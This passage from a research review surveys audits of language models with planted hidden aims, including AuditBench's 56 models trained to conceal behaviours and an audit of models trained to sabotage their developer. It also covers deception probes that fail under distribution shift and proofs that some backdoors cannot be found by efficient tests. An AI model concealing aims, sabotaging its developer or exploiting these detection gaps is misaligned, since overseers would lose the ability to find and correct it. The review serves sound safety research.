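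‖h − R(z)‖²

as small as possible, so the text has to contain most of the information in h. The finished tools recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. Nothing in the formula requires the text to be true, and it sometimes contains false details, such as a king whom the original passage never mentions.

Agents with this tool found the aim without access to the training data. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then read descriptions of the model's activations that mentioned "known reward model biases". A sparse autoencoder trained on general text did not reliably help. When the agents could search only the data from the first stage, the search alone worked well and the descriptions added nothing.

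This is good evidence that activations can reveal an aim that the model conceals in conversation. But the translating copy started with the weights of the audited model, which had been trained on the invented documents, so some of its text may come from that training rather than from the activations. The results also depended on the layer. Translations from a later layer often mentioned particular preferences but not the idea that connects them.

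### Fifty-six planted behaviours

So that their results would not depend on a single model, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours. These included flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They instilled each behaviour in two ways and trained the model not to confess in two ways, which gave four versions per behaviour. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per run and succeeded if any of them was right.

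| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, with many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing from a prescribed opening, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three methods without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

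The three best tools make the model produce text in an unusual format, where it is more likely to reveal what it learned in training. They do not look inside the model.

How much the internal tools helped depended on how the researchers trained the model. When the model had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, five internal tools raised the agents' average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. When it had learned from example conversations instead, the rate stayed at about 34%. After the stronger training against confession, agents did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse with internal tools than without them.

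With one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs using chat alone and in eight using a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's features were related to AI policy, which led the agent to ask the right questions. The agent succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations, and in 15 with the best external tools. But steering models towards honesty, another internal method, often made them admit to faults they did not have, and the agents wasted time on these.

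The success rates are generous because nine wrong guesses aren't penalised. All 56 models also had a planted behaviour, so the test doesn't show how often an auditor would flag a harmless model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two harmless models alongside three that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. However, the saboteurs weren't trained to conceal what they did, and the samples are very small. By the formula behind the rule of three, no misses in three models is compatible with a miss rate of up to 63%, and no false alarms in two is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 78%.

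### Whether planted faults are too easy to find

Szablewski and colleagues suspected that planted behaviours are unrealistically easy to find because researchers usually plant them by training a finished model on a narrow set of examples. They gave small models of about a billion parameters one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines when the topic was military. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that each quirk appeared about equally often.

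The internal tools' success still varied greatly with the training method. The tools often had more trouble finding the quirk when the researchers mixed it into the model's normal training, which is closer to how a real fault would arise. The quirk was generally much harder still to find when the model had learned it by imitating another model's answers. This casts doubt on the success rates in *AuditBench*, whose models all had narrow training, although it is unclear how far results for such small models apply to large ones.

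Faults that nobody planted are a better test. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviour from language models and found causes by editing the prompts. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a short program in 26 of 30 answers, giving the output range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9 when it is 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 answers.

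They then asked separate AI agents to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Some agents saw only the conversation, while others could also use an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or the translation tool of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. None of the three tools improved the predictions, and this held for agents from three companies. Three of the researchers had also worked on the translation tool, so they had no obvious reason to want it to fail.

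Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the same tools do better on planted faults because a concept such as "reward model bias" stands out in a conversation about omelettes, while a natural error usually comes from something already in the prompt, such as a misleading name. The tools report both the name and the error but rarely connect them. Among the edits that changed the behaviour, the translations explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases. The agents could only read activations, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment the agents were supposed to predict. The negative result therefore doesn't cover steering and other interventions.

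### A test for memorisation

Looking inside a model may work better when the auditor knows what computation to expect. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) trained two copies of a 33-million-parameter network, which had already learned to write short stories, to translate requests into database queries. For "Pull up url from safekeeping copy", the correct query is SELECT website FROM backup. The request doesn't contain the words "website" and "backup", so the model should take them from the schema, the description of the database's tables and columns. One copy saw the schema with every training example, while the other never saw it and had to memorise which words go together.

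On new requests, the copies achieved these results:

| Training | Schema shown in the test | Correct field names | Query entirely correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without schema | No | 93.5% | 72.1% |
| Without schema | Yes | 83.6% | 10.4% |
| With schema | No | 40.4% | 0.0% |
| With schema | Yes | 99.1% | 94.0% |

The top row shows how a test on unseen data can mislead. The memorising model gets almost 94% of the names right without seeing the database, because the word pairs in the test resemble those in training. If the same column were named "link" in a new database, the memorised pairs would not help.

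The internal test uses 100 pairs of prompts that differ in only one word of the schema. For each prompt, let d be the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the wrong one. The effect of changing the word is

Δ = d(original) − d(altered)

An example passes if it meets three rules. First, the change must matter, with Δ above 0.4. Second, copying the activations at that word from the original run into the altered run, at a single layer, must restore at least 90% of the difference. For instance, if d is 3 for the original prompt and 1 for the altered one, copying must raise it to at least 2.8. Third, the layer that works most often across all examples must also work for this one.

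The model trained with the schema passed the internal test in 76 of 100 cases, and the memorising model passed in 59. The gap in entirely correct queries was larger, at 22 points, so accuracy also showed a difference between the models. Habibi and colleagues argue that accuracy hides this difference, but they base that on the gap in field names, which was only about five points. The memorising model could also be identified simply by showing it the schema, which reduced its share of correct queries to 10.4%. An auditor with only one model and a pass rate of 59% would have trouble deciding whether it had memorised its answers.

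The second rule is also a weak test, because the two prompts differ in only one word. Copying the activations at that word in an early layer is nearly the same as restoring the original word, and most of the passing examples recovered through the first three layers. The test is therefore stronger evidence that the schema influences the answer than that the model has a dedicated mechanism for reading it. Habibi and colleagues recommend their approach only for tasks with a well-defined correct method, such as looking up a name, and not for open-ended writing.

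### Explanations that fail on new inputs

An explanation of a network is most useful if it predicts what the network will do with unfamiliar inputs. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a small transformer that learned to close brackets in the right order. After "([", for example, the next closing bracket must be "]". The model had to remember up to ten open brackets of 20 types.

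Researchers often simplify a network before interpreting it by keeping only the directions in which its activations vary most. Friedman and colleagues ran such a simplified network as a model. When they kept only four directions in one attention component, it made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfect but the simplified version often gave different answers, so anyone relying on the simplification would have underestimated the network.

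In another simplification, which erred the other way, the researchers made the component attend to only one earlier bracket, as a tidy human-written method would. This version matched the original except on brackets nested more deeply than in the training examples. There, the original got about 75% right and the simplified version did slightly better, so anyone relying on the simplified version would have missed some of the original network's failures. The researchers also found larger errors on unfamiliar data in models that completed computer code.

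*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives one reason for such errors. Features that are harder to compute may account for less of the variation in the activations, so simplifying the activations can remove them. In one small network, the researchers could identify an easy feature perfectly by keeping two directions, but they did no better than chance on the hard one until they kept at least four.

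### Lie detectors under distribution shift

A detector can work without a full explanation of the model. Linear probes, which recognised concepts well in AxBench, can also be used to look for deception. A probe calculates a weighted sum of the model's activations and raises an alarm if the sum exceeds a threshold. The scores below use the same scale as AxBench's detection scores, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

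In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), three of five probes for deception scored 1.000 on data like their training data, but the best score on two other datasets combined was 0.722. In one of those datasets, as in training, only the instructions distinguished honest from deceptive samples, and four of the five probes scored above 0.95. In the other, the deception was in the answers themselves, and the best score was 0.706. A similar probe on a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, had scored 0.964 on that dataset, so model size may help.

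A probe for truth can even rate lies as true. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that truth probes trained only on cases where the model complied scored near zero on deceptive answers. In those training cases, the true answer is also the one the model is about to give, so a probe can learn to recognise either. A probe that learned to recognise the coming answer will get the result backwards when the model lies. Probes trained on a mixture of honest and deceptive cases scored 1.000, which shows that the information was present even when the model lied.

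More varied training data also helped in Kumar (2026), *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*. Probes that had scored above 0.96 on clean tests became unreliable when the style of the text changed. After training on several styles, they averaged 0.979 to 0.983 on styles left out of training. This is encouraging, but the fix depended on knowing that style was the problem, and a deceptive model may differ from the training examples in a way nobody has thought of.

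Even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms when deception is rare. Suppose it catches 95% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct. The detector can still help decide which answers a person should read.

### Faults that no efficient test can find

In all these cases, a better method might still find the fault. But in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that there are faults no practical test can find. They describe a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. A dishonest company could build in a backdoor, so that changing a few digits of the requested amount gets any application approved.

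Their first theorem applies to any classifier h. The company can turn it into a classifier h̃ and keep a secret key with which it can slightly alter any input to get the output it wants. For every efficient testing algorithm that lacks the key and can only submit inputs and see the outputs,

P(the algorithm finds an x with h̃(x) ≠ h(x)) is negligible

"Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's length. "Negligible" means that the probability shrinks faster than the inverse of every such power. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which much of internet security also relies on. The bank can therefore test as many applications as is practical and find nothing, even if the tester has the original classifier for comparison. This theorem doesn't rule out finding the backdoor by reading the weights.

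The second theorem covers a tester who receives all the weights and the training data, but it applies to far fewer networks. It shows that no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored classifier from one without a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two simple training methods, random Fourier features and ReLU networks with one hidden layer, in which part of the network consists of random numbers. The company follows the prescribed training but chooses these numbers dishonestly. The first proof assumes that certain problems about lattices are hard, and the second assumes that certain problems about hidden patterns in random data are hard. Neither proof covers a language model trained in the usual way.

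The second theorem also limits formal verification. Suppose an efficient verifier never made a false claim and could prove even 1% of the honest networks robust. It could never prove a backdoored network robust, because a small change to any input can alter that network's result. Its verdicts would therefore help tell the two kinds of network apart, which the theorem rules out. For these training methods, an efficient verifier that makes no false claims must almost always fail to prove honest networks robust too.

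How a fault gets into a network affects whether a defender can reconstruct it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who controls only the labels on training examples, which mark whether each input should trigger the bad behaviour. If training on these examples teaches the model the secret rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn the rule too. So the attacker can't install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. But the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the fault, and an auditor who doesn't know whether there is a fault has none, so the result applies to reconstructing the rule and not to detecting that it exists.

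Goldwasser and colleagues also discuss protection that doesn't depend on detection. If the bank supplied the random numbers and could verify that the company had followed the training procedure, the company could not use the second method. This would require control over training, which an auditor who receives a finished model doesn't have.

### Certificate or evidence

Anthropic's researchers mostly present their internal tools as sources of evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using their translations to suggest hypotheses, which auditors should then check in other ways. In their experiments with Claude Opus 4.6, there were 10 evaluations out of 16 for which the translations suggested, in more than 5% of transcripts, that the model suspected it was being tested. In seven of these 10, the model never wrote down such a suspicion. But the researchers do not treat the percentages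 as accurate, and in the blackmail test the translations detected fewer suspicions than the model had written down.

Karvonen and colleagues are more sceptical. They point out that developers use these tools where nothing else can check the answer, so it is hard to know how far to trust the tools. They also examined four published cases in which the translations had helped explain a model's behaviour. In each, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

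Habibi and colleagues want future benchmarks to require "mechanism certification" alongside accuracy, but a model that had only memorised had a pass rate of 59%, which is a poor basis for certification. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that Anthropic's audit would detect current Claude models if they were overtly trying to sabotage the company. They do not extend this conclusion to a model that hides what it is doing.

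The value of a clean audit depends on how often the audit would have found a fault if there were one. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and that her method never raises a false alarm. If the method finds 58% of hidden aims, as the best tool in *AuditBench* did, a clean result lowers the probability to about 4.5%. If it finds 22%, the average across tools for the hardest kind of model in that study, the probability falls only to about 8%. Sheshadri and colleagues do not know which of their training methods best resembles how a future model might acquire such an aim, so the auditor can't tell which detection rate to use.
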